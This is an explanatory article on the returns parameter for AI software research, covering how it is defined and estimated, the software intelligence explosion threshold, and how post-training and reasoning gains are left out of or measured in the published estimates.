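# Post-training and reasoning gains in estimates of the returns to AI software research

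## What is the returns parameter, and what does it decide?

Economists and AI forecasters use the returns parameter (r) to describe how well research effort turns into better AI software. It is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research input, meaning all the work that has ever gone into the field, doubles. Its value matters most for a future in which AI systems do all the research that improves AI. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. Forecasters call the acceleration a software intelligence explosion when better software alone sustains it, with computing hardware roughly fixed.

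The mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, but the returns parameter comes from growth economics. Charles Jones proposed the underlying equation in 1995 to explain why economies needed ever more researchers to keep growing at the same pace. Economists later applied the equation to single technologies such as computer chips and crops, and then to software.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce as they get better and faster at research, and the larger workforce then produces better AI systems. Software gets most of the attention because a developer can put an improved system to work on research almost at once, while better chips need years of manufacturing and construction. The workforce could be very large from the start.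 Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher a working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way, and it assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than present ones.

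Diminishing returns work in the other direction, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates both effects with a toy model. A single AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen. Two researchers need three months for the six papers, four researchers need four and a half months for the eighteen, and progress keeps slowing even though the workforce grows. Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. Two researchers finish in a month and a half, and if the number of papers required keeps rising by half each time, every doubling takes three quarters as long as the last. Progress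 stays at a constant pace if the number of papers required exactly doubles each time, which corresponds to r = 1. A requirement that triples corresponds to an r of about 0.63, and one that rises by half to an r of about 1.7.

### The equation and the threshold

The usual model puts the same contest into one line:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is effective research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how progress changes when more people work at the same time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this a "stepping-on-toes" effect. If researchers duplicate one another's work, doubling their number less than doubles progress, and λ is below 1. The exponent β (beta) stands for "fishing out", the tendency of ideas to get harder to find as the field advances.

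The role of β is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the speed of improvement into a growth rate:

(1/A) · dA/dt = A^(−β) · E^λ

If β is 1, a constant workforce produces half the growth rate each time software quality doubles. If β is zero, ideas don't get harder to find, so a constant workforce produces exponential growth indefinitely.

Under full automation, E depends on A. Chan and colleagues consider two ways better software could enlarge the workforce. If A measures inference efficiency, or how little compute a model needs to perform a fixed task at a fixed level, then doubling A lets the same hardware run twice as many AI researchers. If A measures training efficiency, or how little training compute is needed to reach a fixed level of performance, then doubling A yields a more capable system instead of more copies. Chan and colleagues assume that effective labour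 also grows in proportion to A in this case, but they admit that this is questionable because nobody knows how many extra researchers a given gain in capability is worth. In both cases E = kA, where k is a constant that depends on the hardware.

Substituting kA for E gives

dA/dt = k^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by A again gives the growth rate:

(1/A) · dA/dt = k^λ · A^(λ−β)

The sign of λ − β determines how the growth rate of software changes. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as software improves, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. If the two are equal, software grows exponentially at a constant rate. The returns parameter is r = λ/β, so the growth rate rises when r > 1.

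This ratio equals the number of doublings in the opening definition. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, solve the equation and find that A^β rises linearly with the accumulated total of E^λ. When λ is 1, that total is cumulative research. Once the starting level is small enough to ignore, doubling cumulative research doubles A^β, so A doubles 1/β times. When λ differs from 1 but labour has been growing exponentially, the same argument gives λ/β doublings.

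Notation varies between authors. Ord uses r for the whole exponent 1 + λ − β. His r and the ratio λ/β cross 1 at the same point and are close whenever β is near 1, but they differ elsewhere.

The version of the model above also ignores the fact that AI research needs compute for experiments as well as labour. Epoch AI warns in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* that the model overstates the case for an explosion if better software does little to reduce the compute that experiments need. It also cautions that the derivation of the threshold is cleanest for inference efficiency, while the data on computer vision, one of the fields it examined, concern training efficiency. An r of 1 in those data therefore does not mean exactly what it means in the model.

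### Balanced growth and the usual shortcut

Estimating λ and β separately requires detailed records of software quality and research effort over time, and few such records exist for AI. Most analysts therefore use a shortcut that needs only two growth rates. They assume balanced growth, meaning that research input and software quality both grow at constant rates.

Write g_A for the growth rate of software quality and g_E for the growth rate of research input. The equation for the growth rate was g_A = A^(−β) · E^λ. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

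log g_A = −β · log A + λ · log E

The next step is to ask how each side changes over time. Under balanced growth g_A is constant, so the left side does not change at all. On the right, log A changes at the rate g_A and log E at the rate g_E. This leaves

0 = −β · g_A + λ · g_E

and therefore

r = λ/β = g_A / g_E

Suppose software quality doubles every six months and research input doubles every nine months. Their growth rates in natural logarithms are about 1.39 and 0.92 log points per year. A rate of 1.1 log points per year is about a threefold annual rise. The ratio of the two growth rates is r, which is 1.5 here and can be calculated without knowing λ or β.

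The shortcut fails when growth is not steady. If software progress is speeding up or slowing down, the left side of the equation is not zero, and the ratio of growth rates reflects that change as well as the returns to research. Erdil and colleagues call the shortcut the "naive method" and recommend it only for rough calculations. They find that its estimates can differ from more rigorous ones by a factor of three or more in realistic cases, and that it probably overstates r substantially for Stockfish, a chess program with unusually complete records.

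In AI, the assumption of steady growth is weakest for the recent period. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, assume constant software progress in their estimates because they have only an average growth rate. They think the evidence for this assumption is weak and suggest that reasoning models may have sped progress up. A new training method that improves quickly in its first years could well produce unbalanced growth.

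### How fast a value above 1 would be

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which gives an r of about 1.39. They got both values by averaging Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three subfields of AI. In two of those subfields, the uncertainty range for r extends below 1.

The difference λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of software quality therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. For the length of the first doubling Chan and colleagues use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how fast training efficiency doubles now. The second doubling then takes about 3.4 months and the third about 2.6, and by the ninth the time is down to roughly two weeks. A tenfold rise in the growth rate needs about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine and add up the series:

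4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks. Software quality would have risen several hundredfold by then.

The 17-month figure also depends on the length of the first doubling, which scales the whole timeline, and on the size of λ. Eth and Davidson suppose that the number of AI researchers would already have cut the doubling time to about a month when full automation arrives. From that starting point, the same series reaches the tenfold mark in under four months. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the workforce more than doubles the rate of progress, which is hard to reconcile with researchers getting in each other's way. If λ is 1 instead, and β is lower in the same proportion so that r stays at 1.39, reaching the tenfold mark takes about 23 months. So r determines whether progress accelerates, while λ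 − β and the starting pace determine how soon the acceleration becomes noticeable.

Progress could still be fast at first if r were below 1. Eth and Davidson calculate a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. Each later doubling takes about 35% longer than the last (41 days, then 55, 74 and 100), but software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year, before the slowdown becomes severe.

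r cannot stay above 1 forever. If the series in the example continued without end, it would add up to about 19 months, and software quality would be infinite by then. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. He compares the model to exponential growth in biology, which often describes the early part of a process accurately, until some limit bends the curve into an S shape. Eth and Davidson point out that a fixed stock of hardware can run only a finite number of different algorithms, so there is a best one, and r must fall as researchers approach it. No one knows how far away that limit is.

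Ord also shows that growth can become infinite at a finite date only if the time from one AI system to its improved successor shrinks towards zero. That is unlikely, because training runs and experiments take time. If each round takes some fixed minimum time, growth can still be faster than exponential, but not infinite. The equation is best read as describing a limited period, though that period could cover a very large range of capabilities.

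### The stages of training

The A in the equation covers every way of getting more out of the same hardware. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses a typically broad definition of software that includes algorithms, data, fine-tuning, techniques that let a model think for longer, and scaffolding (the program around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks). Measurements of A have been much narrower because of how developers build language models.

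The first stage of training, traditionally the largest, is pretraining, in which the model reads a vast quantity of text and learns to predict what comes next. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but mostly continues text in the style of its sources. Post-training covers everything developers do to improve the model after that. An early and familiar form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. OpenAI made ChatGPT by modifying an existing model, GPT-3.5, to hold informative conversations. Some authors also count prompting and tool use as post-training, although these change only how people use the model.

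Reasoning training is a newer kind of post-training. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, and writes out its reasoning step by step before it answers. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to use the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers.

OpenAI released an early version of o1, the first reasoning model open to the public, in September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) compares it with GPT-4o, the company's earlier general-purpose model. On the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74% with a single attempt at each. Scores for o1 rose steadily with more compute for reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each problem. OpenAI said the limits on scaling this approach "differ substantially"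 from those of pretraining.

Since then, post-training has become a main source of progress. Capability improvements increasingly come from refining models after their initial training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international scientific assessment.

As Chan and colleagues note, most estimates of r leave out improvements outside pretraining. For example, when Ho and Whitfill apply the shortcut to language models, they take g_A from studies of training efficiency, but their research input includes all of OpenAI's staff and its total spending on compute. The staff and compute used for post-training therefore count in the denominator of r, while most of the gains they produce are missing from the numerator. If gains from pretraining and post-training multiply, their growth rates add, so the missing term is the growth rate of the gains from post-training.

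## What do the published estimates measure, and what do they leave out?

Published estimates of r for software range from about 0.8 to 4. Much of the spread arises because researchers counted different things as software quality and research input. No estimate's measure of software quality fully includes the gains from post-training. The table lists the main results. SAT solvers are programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true, and linear programming is a standard method of optimising under constraints.

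| Source | Field | Output measured | Research input | Years of output data | Central r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | Computing time for equal play | Tests of proposed changes | 2013–2024 | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | Training efficiency | Unique authors | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Sample efficiency | Unique authors | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
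| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers | Running time | Unique authors | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | Running time | Unique authors | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software as a whole | Efficiency, adjusted upward for other gains | Mostly numbers of researchers | Mostly 2012–2023 | roughly 1 to 4 | none (a judgment) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Training efficiency | Papers published | 2012–2023 | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
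| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Training efficiency | Papers published | 2012–2022 | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | Sample efficiency | Papers published | 2015–2019 | about 1.2 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Training efficiency | OpenAI's staff and compute, 2022–2025 | 2012–2023 | about 0.96 | none |

### One good record and several thin ones

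Computer chess has the best data. The developers of Stockfish record how many points each new version gains in Elo, the rating system for chess players. Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into computing time, measuring software quality by how little computation the program needs to play at a given strength. They measured research input by the number of tests developers ran each day on proposed changes.

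Separate estimates of λ and β from 255 observations of software quality were about 0.39 and 0.48, which give an r of 0.83. The standard error is 0.15, so r could be above 1. The shortcut of dividing efficiency growth (55% a year) by growth in testing (23% a year) would have given 2.4. But efficiency growth was far from steady, with a jump in 2020 when the developers added a small neural network for judging positions.

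Epoch AI gives the chess result more weight than the others because the data are better. Eth and Davidson consider image recognition a closer guide to frontier AI.

For the other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over several years. Training efficiency in computer vision doubled every 9 months. In reinforcement learning, sample efficiency, meaning how little practice a system needs to learn a task, doubled every 11 months. The rate for SAT solvers, which underlies the highest central value in the table, is much rougher. Erdil and colleagues combined an earlier study's conclusion that better algorithms contributed at least as much as better hardware with Moore's law, the rule of thumb that hardware doubles in efficiency every two years.

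Because a single growth rate gives researchers no curve to fit, Erdil and colleagues began with a very wide range of possible values for r, with 90% of the probability between 0.03 and 37.5, and used the observed growth rates to narrow it. In the two AI fields, the results were close to those from the shortcut, at 1.44 against 1.45 for computer vision and 1.58 against 1.66 for reinforcement learning. These estimates are in effect ratios of two growth rates with error bars. If the measured growth rate of software quality is a third too low because it omits some kind of progress, r will also be about a third too low.

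### Counting the research

An error in the growth of research input matters just as much. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues measured input by counting the people who wrote papers that OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic work, files under both computer vision and deep learning. A 9-month doubling time and a ratio of 1.45 imply that this count nearly doubled every year. Few people combined the two subjects in 2012, and narrow measures of research often grow much faster than broad ones because they start from a lower base. A count of everyone in computer vision would probably have grown more slowly and produced a higher r from the same output data.

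One basic test of a proxy is whether it explains progress better than the assumption that research has no effect. The chess data pass this test (p = 0.004), but according to Erdil and colleagues, the productivity and researcher figures that economists use for the US economy do not. No one can run the test on the AI estimates, because each relies on a single growth rate.

Ho and Whitfill applied the same statistical method to language models, using the number of papers on natural language processing and deep learning as research input. (Chan and colleagues describe this input as the number of unique authors instead.) The central value of 1.89 is Ho and Whitfill's highest, and language models are the only one of their three fields in which the whole interval lies above 1.

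They doubt the count of papers as a proxy for two reasons. Much AI research consists of training models, which the count doesn't record directly. The count also misses spillovers, or ideas from other fields. For example, the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, uses "residual connections", an idea that owes much to work in computer vision. Adding every computer vision paper to the count would not solve the problem, since most have nothing to do with language models.

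Their second proxy is the staff and compute of one company, OpenAI, after it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Spending on compute grew by about 1.3 log points per year (3.7-fold) and staff by about 0.85 (2.3-fold). To combine the two, Ho and Whitfill needed to know how strongly research input responds to each. They assumed competitive markets, in which compute's share of research spending equals the percentage by which research input rises when compute rises by 1%. OpenAI's 2024 budget included $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which makes the share 59%. A broader calculation that includes equity gives about 75%, and they took the average, 67%. With software quality growing at 1.1 log points per year, the shortcut gives

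r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

The estimate of r depends much more on the proxy for research than on the choice of share. With nearly the same growth rate for software, r is 1.89 when the proxy is papers and 0.96 when it is OpenAI's resources. Raising the share from 59% to 75% only lowers r from 0.99 to 0.93.

OpenAI also builds on work done elsewhere, so its own resources are too narrow a measure of research input. Ho and Whitfill think staff and compute have probably grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies. If so, including universities would lower the growth of research input and raise r. They also give the counterargument that ideas from outside the leading companies may be much less useful, because no one knows whether they work at the scale of frontier models.

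An r of 1.89 might not be enough for an explosion if hardware is fixed. In the OpenAI calculation, compute accounts for about two thirds of the response of research input. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if compute for experiments stops growing and only the number of AI researchers rises, the value to compare with 1 is about a third of r. That lowers the central estimate for language models to 0.63, though its interval still reaches 1.07. The result depends on an assumption about how far extra labour can make up for missing compute.

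### The growth rate behind the language-model estimates

The figure of 1.1 log points per year comes from work on pretraining. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected results for 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They took most of the results from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. Each model had a score on at least one of three standard text collections, two made from Wikipedia articles and the third the Penn Treebank.

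The scores measure perplexity, or how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Perplexity falls in a fairly regular way as a model gets more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and more training data. Ho and colleagues assumed that better software has the same effect as more of both:

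effective parameters = N · e^(at)

effective data = D · e^(bt)

N is the actual number of parameters, D is the actual amount of data, and t is time in years. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so better software raises effective compute at a rate of a + b. The fitted values are about 0.06 for a and 0.90 for b, but the split between them is very uncertain, and only the total is statistically distinguishable from zero. In the main estimate, the compute needed to reach a fixed perplexity halved every 8.4 months. That is a yearly gain of 0.99 log points, or 2.7-fold, which later authors usually round up to threefold.

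The 95% interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months. If research input grows as it did at OpenAI, the two ends correspond to an r of 1.6 and 0.5, so uncertainty in this measurement alone is enough to put r above or below 1. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) uses updated data and gives an even wider interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold per year.

The model also makes software quality depend only on publication date, as if every developer had equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho acknowledges that he made this assumption in his own work and that it could substantially bias the growth rate in either direction.

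The study by Ho and colleagues offers little support for the assumption of constant progress. They compared growth before and after several cutoff years between 2016 and 2020, and found a pronounced difference only for 2017. They caution that they could not have detected a modest change in speed with their data.

They also warn against extrapolating the trend over long periods. The trend implies that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, but their data contain no direct evidence of even a 10,000-fold gain.

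### Why text prediction misses post-training

Ho and colleagues deliberately excluded post-training improvements such as better fine-tuning, search methods and chain-of-thought prompting (asking a model to write out its reasoning). They chose perplexity because many papers report it and it fits easily into existing equations for how models improve with scale. It also let them compare models over more than a decade, whereas most tests of practical ability become too easy within a few years.

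Ho and colleagues could not have measured most of these gains with perplexity, even if they had wanted to include them. A perplexity test records the probability a model assigns to each next token in an existing text. Because the model doesn't write anything during the test, it can't work through a problem, notice a mistake or use a tool, so techniques that help it do these things improve its score little or not at all.

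Reasoning training is the clearest case of an improvement that perplexity measures poorly. The training that made o1 much better than GPT-4o at mathematics gives a model little help in predicting the next word of an encyclopedia article. Reinforcement learning from human feedback also improves a model's answers more than its predictions of existing text. Either kind of training could even make perplexity worse while making the model much more useful. Some post-training, such as fine-tuning on text that resembles the test, would lower perplexity, but it has little to do with the recent gains in reasoning.

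The sample also ends in 2023, before OpenAI released o1, so no measure of performance can show the effect of reasoning training in these data. In Ho and Whitfill's calculation for OpenAI, the growth rate for software covers 2012 to 2023, while the growth rate for research input covers 2022 to 2025, when the company was hiring people and buying compute partly to develop reasoning models.

The paper count has a similar mismatch, because papers on fine-tuning and prompting also fall under natural language processing and deep learning. Researchers could either add the missing gains to the growth of software quality, or remove post-training research from the input and estimate r for pretraining alone. The second remedy would also raise r if post-training research has grown faster than the rest, as it probably has since 2022, but companies don't publish how their research is split between post-training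 and other work.

### Which way the omissions point

In 2025, Eth and Davidson tried to account for what the efficiency data leave out. They started from the estimate of r = 1.4 for computer vision and a preliminary analysis by Epoch, which suggested that r for language models was at least as high. They then considered two upward adjustments.

The first covers improvements that multiply the gains from better training algorithms, including post-training and methods that make models run faster. Eth and Davidson think these could raise r by up to a factor of two. They cite Anthropic's estimate that post-training improves models each year as much as tripling training compute would. Anthropic put the gain from algorithmic efficiency at 2.8-fold a year. The natural logs of the two rates are 1.10 and 1.03, so including post-training slightly more than doubles the growth rate of software quality.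 But Anthropic called its figure an "informal estimate" and, as Anson Ho points out, gave no reasoning for it.

The second adjustment is for new capabilities, which Eth and Davidson think have mattered more than doing old tasks cheaply. They suggest it could plausibly double r again. The two adjustments may overlap, since post-training also produces new capabilities. Eth and Davidson warn against simply adding efficiency gains to capability gains, because a developer can use better training efficiency to make a model cheaper or more capable, but can't put the whole gain toward both.

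Applying both adjustments in full to 1.4 would give 5.6. Eth and Davidson settled on a best guess of roughly 1 to 4, with high uncertainty. They also made a crude calculation for algorithms in general. The median family of algorithms improved by 28% a year on large problems, while US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7%. This gives a ratio of 4, which they advise taking with "an especially large grain of salt". Davidson and Houlden's later estimate for Forethought includes a more explicit adjustment for post-training.

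Chan and colleagues also expect current estimates to be too low because they omit post-training and scaffolding. They add that a proper measure of software quality would combine training and inference efficiency, while existing estimates for AI research use training efficiency. No one knows whether the returns to research are similar for the two. Chan and colleagues also think more capable AI researchers could be worth more than the usual model assumes, since even a very large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius.

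Their main reason to expect a lower r is that training compute grew rapidly throughout the period the data cover, and some of the measured progress may have depended on that growth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that all the improvements it tested together made training about 8 times as efficient at a very small scale. When it extrapolated to 2023 training runs, the switch from an older type of network to the transformer accounted for a 352-fold gain by itself. Scale-dependent improvements like this would contribute less to progress if compute stopped rising.

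Anson Ho weighs the same two corrections. He writes that none of the existing estimates of software progress fully captures post-training, a gap he calls "especially egregious" now that leading companies rely so heavily on reasoning training. He guesses that the gains from all of training are about tenfold a year, which would raise r considerably. But he thinks scale-dependent improvements have inflated existing estimates, and he is unsure which correction is larger. On balance, he now considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than he did before he reviewed the evidence.

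Several newer studies use tests of ability instead of perplexity, so they pick up some post-training gains. Anson Ho still classifies them as mostly about pretraining. Measuring efficiency requires knowing how much compute produced a given result, and companies have published too little about their post-training compute to establish a reliable trend.

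## How large are the gains from post-training and reasoning, and how are they measured?

Researchers usually measure the gains from post-training as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which pretraining compute would have had to increase for a model to reach the same score without the improvement. By this measure, the first reasoning models gained about tenfold over the models they were probably developed from, though gains on individual tests ranged from none to about a hundredfold. These figures describe a single step from one model to another, but calculating r requires a growth rate, which is much harder to obtain.

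### The compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, define the gain as a ratio of training compute. They measure the score of a model trained with compute C, with and without the improvement, and then estimate C′, the training compute a model without the improvement would need to reach the higher score. The gain is C′/C.

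The third step is difficult because usually no one has trained the larger model. Researchers instead take several models from one family, which share most of their design, and fit a curve that predicts test score from pretraining compute. They then find the compute at which the curve reaches the improved score. An S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, suits most tests because scores must lie between 0% and 100%.

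Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, fitted a sigmoid to scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They mixed models from several families, so their curve is rougher than the method ideally requires, but it shows how the calculation works. The curve has the form

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀)))

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, x₀ is the point at which the score reaches 50%, and k is the steepness, which they put at 1.16. Rearranging gives

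ln(score / (1 − score)) = k(x − x₀)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of solving a problem. It rises by 1.16 each time training compute rises tenfold.

GPT-3.5 solved 48.1% of the problems by itself and 68.1% with Reflexion, a program that makes a model review its failed attempts and try again. The log odds of these scores are −0.08 and 0.76, a difference of about 0.83. Dividing by 1.16 gives 0.72, so the gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^0.72, or about 5.2. GPT-3.5 took roughly 2 × 10^24 arithmetic operations to train, so Reflexion improved its score about as much as training it with 10^25 operations would have. GPT-4 took about ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5 and scored about 79% by itself.

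Comparing two models is enough to set a lower bound on the gain from post-training. Toolformer, a small model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 at arithmetic and factual questions. GPT-3 was trained with about 20 times as much compute, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to at least a 20-fold increase in training compute.

A gain at one scale may not hold at another. LATS, a program that searches through many possible solutions, raised GPT-3.5's HumanEval score from 48.1% to 86.9% and GPT-4's from 79% to 94.4%. On the same curve, these improvements correspond to gains of about 49 and 19. Pretraining gains also depend on scale. Anson Ho points to experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* in which a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type of network at 10^15 operations and 26 times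 as efficient at 3 × 10^16. For this reason, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues treat the gain as a function of compute, which has a single value only at a chosen scale.

Scale dependence also makes the definition of the gain ambiguous. Davidson and colleagues point out that one could equally define it as the compute an improved model saves while keeping the old score, instead of the extra compute the old method would need to match the new score. The two definitions agree if the gain is the same at every scale, but if it grows with scale, the extra compute is the larger figure. Estimates of r usually measure software quality by training efficiency, which corresponds to the compute saved, while studies of post-training mostly report the extra compute.

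### Gains before reasoning models

Davidson and colleagues applied the measure to fourteen examples from before the first reasoning models. They defined post-training broadly to include prompting, tool use, scaffolding, better fine-tuning data and methods for choosing among several answers. They took their figures from other researchers' papers and ran no experiments themselves. The table gives some of the results.

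| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of pretraining compute | Cost of running the model, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates; none on translation | about 0.1% | 1 |
| WebGPT (answering questions with a web browser) | over 13 on long answers | about 0.01% | 1 |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one set of language tasks; about 2 on some others | none | 5 to 50 |
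| Chain-of-thought prompting | about 9 on several tests; less on others | none | up to 10 |
| Second model picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on maths word problems | about 0.05% | 200 |
| The same, with feedback on each step of reasoning | a further 8 on harder maths | about 0.001% | no further increase |
| LATS | over 10 on programming | none | about 80 |
| Minerva (fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text) | about 5 on easier tests; over 67 on harder ones | about 10% | 1 |
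| InstructGPT (fine-tuning and human feedback) | over 3,900 on following instructions; none on many language tests | about 0.3% | 1 |

Most of the gains were above 5, and many were above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much compute as pretraining. Some methods did not change the compute needed to run the model, while others raised it a hundredfold or more. The methods with the largest gains tended to need more compute, either for fine-tuning or for running the model.

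The largest estimates deserve the least weight. InstructGPT's 3,900-fold gain comes from asking people which answers they preferred, and OpenAI had trained the model to produce answers that people prefer. For Minerva, Davidson and colleagues also estimated gains by assuming that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, which gave a 1.2 million-fold gain on competition mathematics for fine-tuning combined with taking the most common of many answers. They considered some of these estimates implausibly high. When extra pretraining hardly improves a score, even a modest improvement from post-training corresponds to an enormous amount of pretraining compute, so a very large gain may mean only that pretraining is a poor way to improve on that test.

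A badly trained comparison model also inflates the measured gain. The gain of 9 for chain-of-thought prompting comes from comparing two sizes of Google's PaLM, and Google trained the larger one on too little data for its size. A well-trained model using the same compute would have scored higher and been harder to match. Lifland and colleagues found a gain of only about 1.5 on several tasks when they used newer models without this problem.

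Davidson and colleagues suspected that the combined gain from several methods aimed at the same task is much lower than the product of their individual gains, but they found too few studies that reported results both separately and together to test this.

### The gain from reasoning

In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI applied the method to reasoning models in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They treated o1 as GPT-4o plus reasoning training, and fitted a sigmoid relating the scores of OpenAI's GPT models to their estimated pretraining compute. According to the fitted curve, matching o1's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, would have taken roughly 9 times GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the model's training compute.

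Ho and Berg repeated the calculation with the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of school competition questions, and with a mock version of the AIME. They also compared GPT-4o with o1-preview and o3, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they treated as the same model with reasoning training. Across the OpenAI and Anthropic models, the gains were between 1 and 100, with a central value around 10.

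They judged the improvement plausibly larger than the transformer's, at least on these tests. But the transformer's estimated 352-fold improvement at the scale of 2023 training runs would be larger.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without "extended thinking", in which it reasons at length before answering. Ho and Berg estimated the effect of training by comparing 3.5 with 3.7 without extended thinking, and the effect of thinking for longer by turning extended thinking on in 3.7. The two contributed about equally. Because gains multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain means a factor of about 3.2 from each.

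Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking as without it, depending on how much reasoning Ho and Berg allowed. Even without extended thinking, it wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the half of the gain that Ho and Berg attribute to training includes some benefit from longer answers. Together, the two increases imply that Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking wrote 20 to 60 times as many tokens as the older model. Researchers disagree about whether a gain that requires so many extra tokens counts as software progress.

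The other half of the gain also depends partly on training. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that letting earlier models think for longer was not very effective, and that reinforcement learning made models better at using the extra time. Because training and thinking time work together, any split of the gain between them is partly a convention.

More recent models still gain performance by using more tokens. Goemans and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent tests while using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Anyone who compared the two models without accounting for tokens would attribute the whole difference to better training.

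### How far to trust the tenfold figure

Ho and Berg had to guess which models to pair. OpenAI may have built o3 from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. If so, the gain for o3 includes whatever made GPT-4.1 better than GPT-4o. They based the Claude pair on Anthropic's description of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as an "upgraded version" of its predecessor. If Anthropic also improved the model in other ways, their calculation counts those improvements as gains from reasoning.

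Few other model families could be used to check the result. Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok had too few models for a good curve, Llama had no clear reasoning model, and Google's Gemini models lacked compute estimates. DeepSeek published both a base model, V3, and a reasoning model, R1, but comparing the two would understate the benefit of reasoning training. V3 already had some of that benefit because DeepSeek trained it partly on outputs from an earlier version of R1.

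The curve reflects better pretraining methods as well as more pretraining compute, because newer models in a family usually have both. Scores therefore rise faster along the curve than they would from compute alone, which makes a high score appear to require less compute than it would without the better methods. Ho and Berg warn that this could lead them to underestimate the gain from reasoning.

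For the largest gains, the curve also extends far beyond any real training run. Ho and Berg acknowledge that the amount of pretraining needed to match such a gain may be purely hypothetical, because the world doesn't contain enough text for a run many orders of magnitude larger than existing ones. Developers could generate more text with AI, but that would probably change the relationship between compute and performance. A gain of 100 in such a case is an extrapolation from the fitted curve that no experiment could confirm at present.

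The choice of tests probably pushes the figure upward, because the three tests in the main calculation have short, checkable answers, like the problems used in reasoning training. Even among these tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain with the largest thinking budget was four times as high on the mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond.

Ho and Berg compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on every test in Epoch AI's collection that had scores for both. Scores showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of the tests and improved by more than 5 percentage points on most of the others. Reasoning helped little with guessing where a photograph was taken or with writing fiction. OpenAI also reported minimal gains for o1-preview in personal writing and editing.

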